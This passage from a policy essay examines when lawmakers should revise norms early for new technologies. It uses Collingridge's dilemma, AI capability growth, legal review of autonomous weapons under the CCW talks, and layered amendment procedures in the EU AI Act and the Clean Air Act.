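Governments have often let a technology cause damage first and controlled it afterwards. In Parson's example, people put millions of dirty cars on the road and only then started cleaning them up. He counts the result as a success only if nature does not collapse or change irreversibly in the meantime. The harm from blinding laser weapons is also irreversible, which helps explain why states banned them in 1995, before any army had used them in battle.

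The case for waiting is weaker when the harm is irreversible. Waiting made sense for the grid at 3 percent partly because the region would recover from the blackout and write a better rule. If the region could not recover, it would also lose everything it would have produced afterward, and nobody would benefit from the lesson.

A technology can also become hard to reverse even if it has not yet caused a disaster. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people could control a technology but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

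The grid company might save money for five years by running the AI system without operators. By then the experienced operators would have found other jobs, factories would have signed contracts that assume cheaper electricity, and investors would expect the savings to continue. All of them would have reasons to resist a rule they might have accepted at the start. Parson explains that the benefits of an innovation tend to be immediate and to go to identifiable people, while its harms are often delayed and spread among many. He also cites a related argument by the ecologist Donald Ludwig and two colleagues that when nobody knows how many fish the sea can spare, political pressure favours the optimistic estimates, so fleets catch too many.

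Collingridge's dilemma supports early rules only in part, because it also implies that early lawmakers do not know what to require. His remedies allowed for this ignorance. According to Genus and Stirling, he recommended keeping several technical options open, making technologies less sensitive to error, and preferring many small units to a few large ones that depend on specialised infrastructure. A legislature that does not know how the AI system might fail could still apply this advice to the grid by requiring the company to keep its manual controls working and to divide the region into sections that can run separately.

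### Comparing the speed of law and technology

The EU's AI Act took about forty months to go from the European Commission's proposal in April 2021 to entry into force in August 2024. Meanwhile, AI systems have learned to complete longer tasks. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, then finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) uses a stricter success rate of 80 percent and reports that this length doubles about every four months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) also gives a doubling time of about four months.

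At that rate, task length would double ten times in forty months. If a model could complete one-minute tasks when the Commission published a proposal, its successors could complete tasks of about seventeen hours by the time the law entered into force.

This comparison overstates how much AI progressed while the AI Act was being passed, because progress was slower then. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, which gives fewer than six doublings in forty months, or roughly a fifty-fold increase. METR also considers measurements above sixteen hours unreliable with its current tasks.

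Task length also doesn't measure danger or how badly existing law fits. Fraud law, for example, needs no amendment when a fraudster's software can work for a day instead of an hour. Lawmakers also used part of the forty months to change the text, adding separate rules for general-purpose models that the 2021 proposal lacked. Most of the Act's obligations were to apply some time after it entered into force.

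Courts can be slow too. Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday is still undecided after more than three years. If both processes are slow, a legislature that expects a serious harm has a reason to start early. But it also has a reason not to describe the technology in detail, since the description may be out of date before anyone has to comply with the law.

### Treating speculation as fact

Early lawmaking relies on forecasts, and some philosophers distrust how people use them. Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, criticised debates about nanotechnology and human enhancement that move from an improbable "if" to a "then" that demands attention now. One of his examples is the argument that if machines acquire more and more agency, we need to rewrite our criminal codes to hold them responsible. People then discuss the new codes as though such machines already existed.

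Nordmann's most extreme example is about ageing. One can reasonably say that if we ever conquered ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. Some enthusiasts go from this to claiming that anyone who doubts the research today is complicit in murder. Nordmann contrasted this claim with the warning that the Netherlands will be under water within decades if global warming continues. People responded to that warning by asking whether the trend would continue and whether they could stop it, which kept their attention on the "if".

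Nordmann also complained that people waste scarce ethical concern on incredible futures. He scorned graphs that extend Moore's law, a regularity in the progress of computer chips, to all technology. METR's figures are better evidence than those graphs because they come from tests of actual models. But anyone who extends the four-month doubling for another three years and then legislates for the result is doing what he criticised.

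The grid calculation, done honestly, avoids the mistake because it keeps the "if" as a 5 percent probability. A lawmaker who foreshortened the argument, as Nordmann calls it, would in effect replace 5 percent with 100. The real danger is subtler, since somebody who wants the rule can raise an estimate from 3 to 5 percent and nobody can prove the new figure wrong. Nordmann's point about scarce attention also belongs in the calculation, as part of the £20 million, because legislators who spend a year on blackouts have less time for harms that people already suffer.

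The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics* accepts that people are poor at predicting complex social events, but argues that some anticipation is unavoidable because a new technology may cause serious harm before anyone has developed a remedy. Nordmann might partly agree. His later paper, *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, distinguishes between predicting a transformed world and preparing for accidents in the present one. Firefighters can practise for an aeroplane hitting a nuclear power station, and learner drivers can learn to expect a child to run after a ball, because similar things have happened before. But people in a world transformed by technology will have different experiences and values, and Nordmann thought it paternalistic to judge their technologies by ours.

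On this view, the legislature may require the grid company to keep its operators, since grids and computer programs have both failed many times. It should be slower to decide whether the AI system could one day be a criminal. Companies now sell AI agents that act with little supervision, so machine agency is less speculative than it was in 2007. But judges are still being asked which company should be held responsible for the software, as in Mobley's lawsuit.

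### Statutes that stick

A rule based on a poor forecast can last much longer than the forecast. *How Not to Embarrass the Future* (Dickinson and Frazier, 2025) argues that lawmakers are far more likely to err by acting rashly than by waiting too long. Once a statute is in force, companies reorganise to comply with it, and the people who handle compliance gain an interest in keeping it. A large market can also spread a bad rule beyond its borders. California's flammability rule for furniture became in effect a national standard, and manufacturers sold furniture across the country containing flame retardants whose harm to health became clear only later.

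Dickinson and Frazier see the same problem in bills that apply to AI models above a certain amount of computing power, such as SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act. The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Legislators wanted to reach only the largest models, but ordinary models may soon pass a threshold that only the largest once did. Like Wang and Barocas, Dickinson and Frazier also doubt that computing power is a good guide to harm.

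People who favor applying existing norms would rather rely on the common law. Defamation law, for instance, has never required that a person write the false statement, so judges can extend it to what a chatbot produces. Judges can correct the law in small steps, and each lawsuit uncovers facts about how a product failed that lawmakers could not have known before anyone used it.

This objection is serious, and the grid calculation can include it. Suppose the operators' rule survives long after engineers have made it pointless, and so costs another £20 million. The total cost is then £40 million, and the rule is worthwhile only if the probability of a first disaster is above 8 percent. A legislature that expects the rule to be hard to repeal should therefore demand stronger evidence before passing it, or make it provisional.

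But technologies, like statutes, become hard to change because people build businesses around them and then defend them. The choice between waiting and legislating should depend on which mistake would be harder to undo. Overpaying for unnecessary operators is reversible, but the spread of a dangerous microbe across a continent is not. Lawsuits also usually uncover facts only after someone has been injured. Dickinson and Frazier say that a court's slowness can be a virtue when the alternative is locking in mistakes, which is true when the injuries in the meantime are small enough to compensate. Even they allow targeted, temporary statutes for risks that are truly novel and systemic.

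### Which risks governments have managed well

Parson looked at about forty years of environmental and safety regulation to find out when Collingridge's dilemma had kept governments from managing risks well. This had happened less often than one might expect. He considered what people knew about each risk separately from how well they could control it, and found three kinds of risk that governments had managed well and three that they had found harder to manage. He did not regard the groups as exact or complete.

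| Kind of risk | Examples | Knowledge | Control | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new technology that does harm in a familiar way | Air pollution from burning fuel | Good | Ordinary regulation works, often after a delay | Better |
| A complex system that could fail disastrously | Nuclear power, civil aviation | Limited | Strong, because competent organisations run standard equipment with many safeguards | Better |
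| Research that might itself cause a catastrophe | Early genetic engineering, particle colliders | Very limited | Very strong, because governments fund a small community of researchers | Better |
| A newly discovered way of doing harm | Damage to the ozone layer from refrigerants | Disputed at first | Established industries resist | Worse |
| A harm that depends on how people respond | Smartphones and driving safety | Weak until people use the technology | Hard, because users are many and value their freedom | Worse |
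| A loosely defined technology | AI, nanotechnology, synthetic biology | Weak, because the dangers vary so much | Rules easily hit the wrong target | Worse |

The historical record only partly supports revising norms early. Governments mostly regulated pollution from familiar sources late, and in rich democracies they largely caught up. Whether a technology was new did not by itself predict trouble. Old, widely used products often caused more conflict when scientists discovered that they did harm in an unsuspected way, because their makers had a business to defend.

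Nuclear power and aviation are better evidence for early revision, because regulators imposed strict precautions on both without fully understanding how a disaster might happen. The results have been good on the whole. Parson puts the toll of the 1986 Chernobyl accident at roughly 35 deaths soon afterwards and about 4,000 projected early deaths from cancer, although estimates vary widely. Pollution from coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in the United States in 2010 alone. These figures are also a reason to avoid excessive caution, because a rule that made nuclear power so expensive that utilities burned more coal could cause more deaths than it prevented.

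A good safety record may also be luck. Researchers paused some early recombinant DNA experiments, which joined genetic material from different organisms, then resumed them under tighter laboratory rules. No disaster followed. Parson admits that this could mean the assessment was sound, or that humanity took a dangerous step and survived. A few decades without a disaster provide little evidence about the risk of an event that was never expected more than once in a thousand years.

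He placed AI among the loosely defined technologies, for which a law may easily cover too much or too little. That is still a good description of AI as a whole, but only a few companies, with enormous data centres, train the largest models. A norm for those companies has some of the advantages of nuclear regulation, which a norm for everybody who uses a chatbot almost entirely lacks. Governments will probably also find it easier to control training than a published model, because anyone who has downloaded the model can keep a copy.

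For the hardest risks, Parson recommended acting earlier and under greater uncertainty, even if that meant controlling too much. He wanted technical experts to have more power to adjust the controls as they learned. He acknowledged that this would shift some authority from elected bodies to experts, and that companies would need ways to challenge the experts' decisions.

### Applying norms before anyone is hurt

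Applying an existing norm requires a case, but the case does not have to involve harm. Shavell (2012) points out that officials normally check whether a company complies with a regulation whether or not it has harmed anyone, whereas courts examine its care under the negligence rule only after a harm. This makes negligence cheaper to enforce, but it also leaves dangers unexamined until they cause harm. A regulator has a case to decide as soon as a company applies for a licence or an inspector visits its premises.

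In input/output logic, officials can apply a norm once its condition is true. If the condition is "the company has caused a blackout", they can't apply the norm until a blackout happens, but if it is "the company proposes to change how it controls the grid", they can apply it on the day the proposal arrives.

Many existing norms have this second kind of condition, including the EU's rules on releasing genetically modified organisms and Britain's on self-driving vehicles. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 goes further because it does not name a technology. It requires British employers to protect workers and the public from the risks of their business "so far as is reasonably practicable". An inspector who thinks an activity threatens serious injury can order the employer to stop it before anyone is hurt.

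Legislators in 1974 did not foresee AI-steered warehouse robots, but an inspector can apply the general duty they enacted to those robots today. Because the duty is a standard, the inspector still has to judge what is reasonably practicable. An inspector judging a forklift truck can consult decades of accident reports, but one judging an AI system whose worst failure has never occurred has to rely on the kind of forecast a legislature would use, with less authority to settle disputes about it.

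The grid regulator's options for dealing with the AI system therefore depend on the norms it already has. If the company's licence obliges it to keep the supply secure, the regulator can demand evidence that the system is safe and refuse to let the system run without operators. If the only relevant norm provides for compensating customers after a blackout, the regulator has nothing to apply yet and must ask the legislature for a new norm.

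## Do autonomous weapons need new law, or the old law applied?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires each party to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The duty begins when a state first studies the weapon, so defence ministry lawyers may review it years before it is used. Governments have argued since 2013 over whether these reviews, and the existing rules that reviewers apply, are enough for autonomous weapons.

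An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each strike. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the category depends on what a weapon does, not how it looks, so a drone that a pilot steers onto its target doesn't count. Somebody still has to launch an autonomous weapon, but may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where.

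Whether armies already use autonomous weapons depends on the definition. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, defines them broadly. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) includes systems that armies use against missiles, radars and warships, generally away from civilians and often under human supervision. A stricter definition covers only fully autonomous lethal weapons. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* cites experts consulted by the news agency DPA, who say there is no evidence yet that such weapons are in use.

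### How a reviewer would judge an autonomous drone

Protocol I has three main principles governing attacks. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at military targets, never at civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to check their targets and to limit civilian harm. "Excessive" and "feasible" are standards rather than rules.

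Suppose an army wants to buy a drone that circles over an area for up to two hours, compares what its camera sees with stored images of tanks, and dives on anything that matches. The reviewer starts with two routine checks. The first is whether a treaty bans this type of weapon. Treaties ban chemical weapons and blinding lasers, for example, but none bans a drone with an ordinary explosive charge. The second is whether the drone would cause unnecessary suffering, which the law of war also forbids. The drone passes because its charge injures people in the same way as one that a soldier aims.

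The next step is to use test results to decide whether the drone is indiscriminate by nature, which it would be if nobody could direct it at a specific military target or limit its effects. Suppose the software recognises 95 percent of tanks and mistakes 1 percent of civilian vehicles for tanks. In a desert with 20 tanks and 10 lorries, it would on average pick out 19 tanks and 0.1 lorries. On the edge of a town with 2 tanks and 500 cars, it would pick out about 2 tanks and 5 cars. Most of its targets near the town would be civilian, even though its error rates are the same in both places.

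The law does not give a maximum error rate. Because Article 36 requires a review of whether a weapon's use would be prohibited in "some or all circumstances", the reviewer can approve the drone for deserts and prohibit its use near towns. This is sensible, but it assumes that the drone will perform in war as it did in tests, even though the enemy will be trying to fool it. If the manufacturer later updates the software, the reviewer also has to decide whether the drone is now a new weapon that needs another review.

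Proportionality is harder, because a reviewer cannot judge it in advance for every attack. Attacking a tank beside a clinic risks more civilian harm than attacking the same tank alone in a field, so a commander must judge each attack. But when the commander launches the drone, nobody knows which tank it will find. The commander can estimate the likely harm across the whole search area, but the estimate gets less reliable as the area and flight time increase.

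How existing law applies depends largely on whether the attack is the weapon's launch or its dive. A human judges at launch whether the harm would be excessive, though on rough information, but no human makes that judgment when the weapon dives. Protocol I defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", which fits either reading.

The duty to take precautions raises a similar difficulty. Attackers must call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. An operator with a radio link to the drone can do this. If the enemy jams the link, nobody is watching, so neither problem can become apparent to anyone. A strict reviewer might say the army must build a drone that aborts its attack when it loses contact, because doing so is feasible. But the army may want the drone because it keeps working under jamming.

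Reviewers in two countries could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same drone. They might not learn that they disagreed, because Article 36 of Protocol I does not require states to publish their reviews. Only a minority of the protocol's parties are known to review weapons systematically. The United States, Israel and India never ratified it, although the American military reviews its weapons under its own policy.

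### The case for new law

Supporters of a treaty accept that the existing rules cover autonomous weapons. They argue that the rules are failing because they give uncertain answers in some cases and inadequate protection in others. Their most detailed case is the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), which comments on a draft text by a group of government experts.

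The ICRC is most worried about weapons that target people. The law protects soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, and forbids commanders to order that there be no survivors. A camera might recognise a uniform and a rifle, but it would also have to recognise that the man holding the rifle is trying to surrender. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could be used against people without a significant risk of breaking the law. It also fears that police forces would adopt these weapons and that criminals and armed groups would acquire them.

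For objects, the ICRC would instead limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Other objects become military only through their use, like a civilian bus that carries troops for a day. A weapon that has the bus on its list of targets may strike it after the soldiers have got off and it is carrying passengers again. Earlier versions of the experts' text included this limit, but the July 2026 draft did not.

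Parts of the proposed treaty would not change anyone's duties. One clause prohibits using autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. The ICRC itself says this clause reflects the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. A treaty with only such clauses would settle how to interpret the old norms, but it would create no new duties for states that already interpret them that way.

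The ICRC's two additions would be revisions. The drone that targets tanks would remain lawful, but one that targets people would be illegal however accurate its software was. This would replace standards with rules, so a reviewer could reject a weapon after reading its list of target types, without predicting how it would behave in every battle. But the ban would be deliberately overbroad, since it would also cover attacks that put no civilian at risk, such as one on soldiers in an empty desert.

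### The case that existing law is enough

The US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* argues that the rules on distinction and proportionality bind people, so the commander who uses a weapon must make the legal judgements, not the weapon itself. On this view, a commander who sends the tank-hunting drone over a crowded town has broken the existing rules, and a new treaty would add nothing.

American and Russian officials have also argued that autonomy can save civilians. In *Humanitarian Benefits of Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a 2018 paper to the experts, the United States pointed to weapons that home in on a target more precisely and munitions that disarm themselves if they miss. Russia told the experts in a 2019 paper that autonomous weapons could reduce harm from operators' mistakes and mental state. It thought the law of war already applied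 fully to these weapons and did not need adapting.

The treaty's supporters reply that the law binds a commander who may lack the information to comply. An ICRC leaflet, *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), warns that users will probably not know who or what the weapon will strike. Opponents can answer that an artillery crew shelling a hillside does not know exactly who is there and cannot call back its shells. But someone chose that hillside as the target, whereas the drone's commander chose only the area it would search.

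The disagreement is then about how large the area may be and how long the drone may fly. Existing standards could in principle settle both questions case by case, but they seldom do, because few courts try commanders for misjudging proportionality and armies keep most of the evidence secret.

Those who say existing law is enough still have some good reasons to oppose writing it into a binding treaty. A treaty would have to define autonomous weapons, and a careless definition could cover the air-defence systems that protect ships and cities. Compliance would also be hard to verify, because a drone that waits for a human's approval can look exactly like one that doesn't, and a software update can turn one into the other. A state that obeyed the treaty might therefore face an enemy that was secretly violating it.

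The worry about verification applies to the existing rules too. Outsiders can rarely check how a commander weighed civilian harm, and no government proposes to abandon proportionality for that reason. More precise sensors would also help a human who approves each strike, so the argument about saving civilians supports better sensors but doesn't show that anyone should remove the human. Existing law seems adequate for a drone that targets tanks in a desert. The case for revision is strongest for weapons that target people, because a weapon that fails to recognize a surrender would kill someone the law protects.

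### From guiding principles to the 2026 conference

States have held these talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the parties agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons, and experts met informally from 2014 to 2016. A formal group of government experts followed.

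In 2019 the parties adopted eleven guiding principles. The first confirms that the law of war applies fully to autonomous weapons, and another repeats the duty to review new weapons. The principles also require humans to remain responsible for decisions to use autonomous weapons. Both sides could accept the principles because they are not binding and mostly restate existing law.

At the review conference of December 2021, states had to choose between doing more work on how existing law applies and starting to revise it. According to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021), Portugal proposed a compendium of how existing law applies, and the United States proposed a code of conduct. Most states wanted to negotiate new law. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, mainly blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel for preventing this. The conference told the experts to consider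 proposals, and in 2023 the parties asked them to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument".

The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026, their chairman told a UN preparatory committee. American and Russian delegates had removed a requirement that a human check AI-identified targets before a strike, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*. In October, 163 states supported a resolution calling for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee vote.

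The next review conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, gave experts another two years to develop an instrument. The parties chose the word "develop" for the mandate because some delegations had objected to "negotiate", as the conference's president explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts are also to recommend the instrument's legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol, A News reported. They could therefore finish with a revision of the law or with advice on how to apply it.

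### How consensus protects the old norms

The convention's 128 parties take decisions by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol. If each party were 99 percent likely to accept a text and decided independently, the chance that all of them would accept it would be about 28 percent. Governments influence one another, which helps when most of them agree, but not when one is determined to refuse. Keeping the existing norms requires no consensus, since they continue to apply if the talks fail.

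Russia blocked the agenda on the first day of the November conference by demanding that observers speak only at the end, and no other state backed the demand. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026). Reports conflict about France and Germany. IBTimes UK lists them among the states that wanted a strict timetable for negotiating binding rules, while RBC-Ukraine, which relays the Guardian, lists them among the opponents.

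Russia had reason to block a protocol to the convention rather than let the others write one and then decline to join. A protocol binds only the states that accept it, but it can still affect the states that stay out. Their allies may refuse to take part in operations with forbidden weapons, their suppliers may stop selling parts, and lawyers may come to treat the new rule as customary law that binds every state.

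States that are building autonomous weapons and read existing law as permitting them gain most if no new law is agreed. Delay may also change what the old norms mean. Lawyers interpreting a treaty can consider how its parties have applied it, as long as the practice shows that the parties agree on its meaning. If armies launch drones over ever larger areas and few governments object, the duty to take "feasible" precautions may come to require less. The United States had proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines.

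Consensus also lets a government support a new protocol at little risk if it expects another government to object. RBC-Ukraine lists China, Iran and Ukraine among the states that supported a new protocol or were ready to, and all three make military drones. Nobody can tell how many of the 100 would still be in favour if their votes decided the outcome.

A majority of the parties can call a negotiating conference under Article 8 of the convention despite a veto, as the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots explains in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026). That takes 65 parties, and 66 had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. But Article 8 also requires states to adopt any new protocol "in the same manner as this Convention", which they adopted by consensus in 1980, so a majority could start negotiations without being able to finish them.

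States could instead negotiate a separate treaty outside the convention, as they did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. Five European states that border Russia or its ally Belarus have recently withdrawn from the mine ban because they fear a Russian attack. Rabitz (2023), in *Technology and International Institutions*, assumes, with some caveats, that international responses to new technology generally work better when they are precise and binding. A separate treaty could be precise and binding on its members, but the states whose armies use autonomous weapons most might not join.

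### Why states could ban blinding lasers early

The convention's parties have revised it early once. In October 1995 they adopted by consensus a protocol that bans laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. Several countries had worked on such weapons, and a Chinese company was advertising one, but no army had used them widely.

Lawyers had disagreed about whether the old norms already prohibited blinding lasers. Some thought that deliberately blinding soldiers was illegal because it caused unnecessary suffering. A US Army legal review concluded in 1988 that it was not illegal, partly because the law allowed soldiers to kill the same people. The protocol ended the practical dispute without settling what the old law prohibited. The United States had opposed a ban but changed its policy a few weeks before the parties adopted the protocol.

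The consensus procedure cannot explain this success, because delegates at the same conference used it and failed to agree on landmines. Armies had millions of mines and relied on them, but they could give up blinding lasers without losing much. The protocol still let them use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and disable an enemy's optical equipment, even if this accidentally blinded somebody. Rabitz observes that norms influence behaviour more when states have little material incentive to break them. States had little incentive to use blinding lasers in 1995, but they have a much stronger incentive to use drones that keep flying when the enemy jams their signals.

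Blinding lasers were also easier to define. The ban depends on the injury a weapon is designed to cause, which a reviewer can establish from its power and purpose. An autonomous weapon may cause the same injury as an ordinary one and differ only in how it selects the victim. The ICRC's proposed ban on weapons triggered by a person's "presence, proximity or contact" avoids some of this difficulty by borrowing its wording from the treaty on anti-personnel mines. The proposed ban is nearly as narrow as the one on lasers, since armies could keep autonomous weapons that destroy missiles and tanks. But soldiers on foot are among the main targets of drones in Ukraine, so armies would be giving up weapons they expect to need.

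## How can norms be written so that they can be revised in part?

Under the weapons convention, states need consensus to change a protocol, whether they want to ban a whole class of weapon or correct a line in a technical annex. Legislators can avoid this problem by setting different amendment procedures for different parts of a law. They usually keep the power to change the aims and main duties and let an agency change the details.

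The American Clean Air Act is an early example. Congress required limits on common air pollutants to protect public health with a margin of safety, and left the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set the limits. The agency at first limited all airborne particles, because people were worried about black smoke. *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) describes how the agency switched to limiting particles under 10 micrometres across after studies linked smaller particles more closely to illness, and later added limits for those under 2.5. These revisions changed what officials had to measure but kept the requirement to protect public health.

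This way of drafting is called layering. The EU's AI Act, in its rules for general-purpose models, has similar layers.

| Layer | Clean Air Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Aims | Protect public health | Protect health, safety and fundamental rights while supporting innovation |
| Duties | States must bring their air within the limits | Developers of the most powerful models must evaluate them and reduce their risks |
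| Definitions and thresholds | Which particles count, and how much of them is too much | Which models count as the most powerful |
| Technical methods | How to measure particles | How to count the computation used in training |

Changes to the lower layers are usually easier to make and less disruptive. A developer that has to count its computation differently may only need to change a spreadsheet. If legislators rewrote the duty to evaluate models, the developer might need a new department. If they changed the aims, people could question every duty based on those aims.

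But changing a threshold can have large effects. Raising the AI Act's threshold to 10³⁰ operations, far more than any model trained so far has used, would free almost all developers from the duty to evaluate their models, even though the text of that duty would stay the same. Legislators therefore have to consider how large a change's effects could be, as well as which layer it is in.

### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

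The AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". They must test these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model falls into this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will, according to Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*. It can also contest the presumption by arguing that its model poses no systemic risk despite passing the threshold, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. In both cases, officials apply the existing rule to one model.

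The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It considers the model's capabilities, how many people use it and what tools it can access, among other criteria. The imaginary statute described earlier let an equally capable model go unevaluated because its training took less computation. The Commission could bring that model into the class without a new law.

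Designation applies the Act without revising it, even though it gives a developer new duties. The Act already provides that a model with equivalent capabilities or impact belongs to the class once the Commission decides so. Another developer with a similar model has no extra duties until the Commission decides about that model too. The Act sets no deadline for making a designation. A designated developer can ask the Commission to reconsider after six months.

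Changing the threshold is a revision, since it alters the status of every model between the old number and the new one. Under Article 51(3) of the Act, the European Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because of better algorithms or more efficient hardware. Reuel and Undheim (2024), in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, are therefore mistaken when they criticise the Act for having no provision to update this number. The Commission has said that it could also add thresholds.

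The Commission does this through a delegated act, a binding measure that legislators have empowered it to adopt. It must first consult experts from the member states. Under *Article 97*, the measure then takes effect only if neither the European Parliament nor the Council, where national governments sit, objects within three months. Either can extend this period by three months. According to Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, the Commission can use the same procedure to set methods for measuring and calculating what developers must document, and to update the annexes that list the documents.

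A voluntary code of practice spells out much of what the duties require. Independent experts drafted it with comments from companies, researchers and campaigners, while the Commission's AI Office organised the work. A developer that signs the code can use it to show compliance with the Act, and one that refuses, as Meta did, must do so another way. Rewriting the code would therefore change the accepted way of meeting a duty without changing the duty.

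The Commission can change several other parts of the Act by delegated act, including the list of high-risk uses. Only Parliament and the Council can rewrite the Act's aims and main duties, by passing an amendment. They passed one in 2026, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which among other things postponed some of the Act's duties.

| Change | Who acts | Procedure | Time | Process |
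|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designate a model below the threshold | Commission | Decision about one model, sometimes after an alert from scientists | No fixed period | Application |
| Amend the threshold or a technical annex | Commission | Delegated act, open to objection by Parliament or the Council | Drafting and consultation, then three to six months | Revision |
| Rewrite the code of practice | Independent experts and the AI Office | Drafting rounds with companies and others | About nine months for the first code | Revision |
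| Amend the Act | Parliament and the Council | Ordinary legislation | Under eight months for the 2026 amendment, about forty for the original Act | Revision |

The times in the table only roughly follow the order of the layers, because the speed of a revision also depends on whether anybody has a reason to make it. Legislators amended the Act faster than the experts wrote the first code, because most governments and many companies wanted the change and a deadline was approaching. The Commission had a quicker way to amend the threshold, but the threshold was still 10²⁵ in the consolidated text of July 2026.

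There are reasons both to raise the threshold and to lower it. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) cites estimates that the computation used to train models grew four- to fivefold a year from 2010 to 2024. At fourfold growth, the largest training runs use sixteen times as much computation after two years, which is a reason to raise the threshold before it covers the ordinary models that Dickinson and Frazier worry about. More efficient training is a reason to lower it, because developers can then train equally capable models with less computation.

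Article 51(3) does not specify how much growth or efficiency would make a change "necessary". Kolt and colleagues found the same gap in the other AI frameworks they compared, including the US government's voluntary AI risk management framework, a self-described "living document". They do not think the gap is always a defect, because nobody can list every relevant contingency in advance. That is a fair reason to give officials discretion, but if they don't have to review the threshold by a set date, they can leave it unchanged for years.

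### Review clauses

A review clause requires someone to check whether a norm should be revised. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the Commission to assess every year whether the Act's lists of prohibited practices and high-risk uses need changing. The clause does not itself change the lists, and officials who carry out the review faithfully may conclude that no change is needed.

McCray and colleagues tried to find out how often such promises had any effect in the United States. They asked lawyers, officials and others for examples, searched earlier reports, and collected 32 federal initiatives to reconsider existing rules, mostly in health, safety and the environment. They then looked for what they call planned adaptation. To qualify, a programme had to commit in advance to re-examining a policy, and somebody had to make a systematic effort to gather new evidence for doing so.

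Only five of the 32 qualified: the EPA's air quality limits, aircraft safety, the monitoring of medicines after approval, and separate nutrition standards for people and animals. The researchers had already excluded more than half of the initiatives, either because they could not confirm that anyone had carried them out or because the initiatives changed only minor requirements. Six of the excluded initiatives were promises to review rules every two, three or five years. Some agencies had changed rules without gathering evidence about their effects, while others had gathered evidence but not used it. The highway safety agency, for example, had published a series of studies of its own rules, but staff could not recall anyone using them to change a rule.

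The researchers collected reported initiatives rather than a random sample of rules, and they looked where adaptation was most likely, so five in 32 is not an estimate for American regulation as a whole. But the five include some very important programmes. Particle limits alone accounted for roughly two-thirds of the estimated benefits of all American regulation, if one combines two figures that McCray and colleagues cite.

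The particle programme also shows that a working review clause needs a schedule and funded research. Congress required a review every five years and paid for a ten-year research programme on questions the next reviews would cover. A scheduled review gives scientists and their funders a reason to study whether a rule's assumptions were right, because somebody will want the answer by a set date. They have little reason to do so if everyone treats the rule as permanent. Even so, the EPA repeatedly missed its deadlines and began several reviews only after opponents sued.

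Agencies have defensible reasons to avoid reviews. Staff told McCray and colleagues that they barely had enough money to write new rules, let alone reopen old ones. Companies may be reluctant to comply with a rule that might soon be relaxed, and a reversal can make an agency look weak. More surprisingly, companies and campaigners, who spend heavily on fighting new rules, rarely press for reviews of old ones. McCray and colleagues suspect that companies often prefer a poor rule to a changing one, and that campaigners expect to lose if they have to contest the same rule again.

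In two 2019 papers, one of them called *Built to Learn*, Lori Bennear and Jonathan Wiener of Duke University argued that reviewing rules helps when the world is changing quickly, but creates uncertainty for people who planned around the old rule. Review can also make a first agreement easier, since people who dislike a rule may accept it if they know it will be reopened. They later surveyed American review requirements in *Periodic Review of Agency Regulation* (2021), which they wrote for a federal body that advises agencies on procedure.

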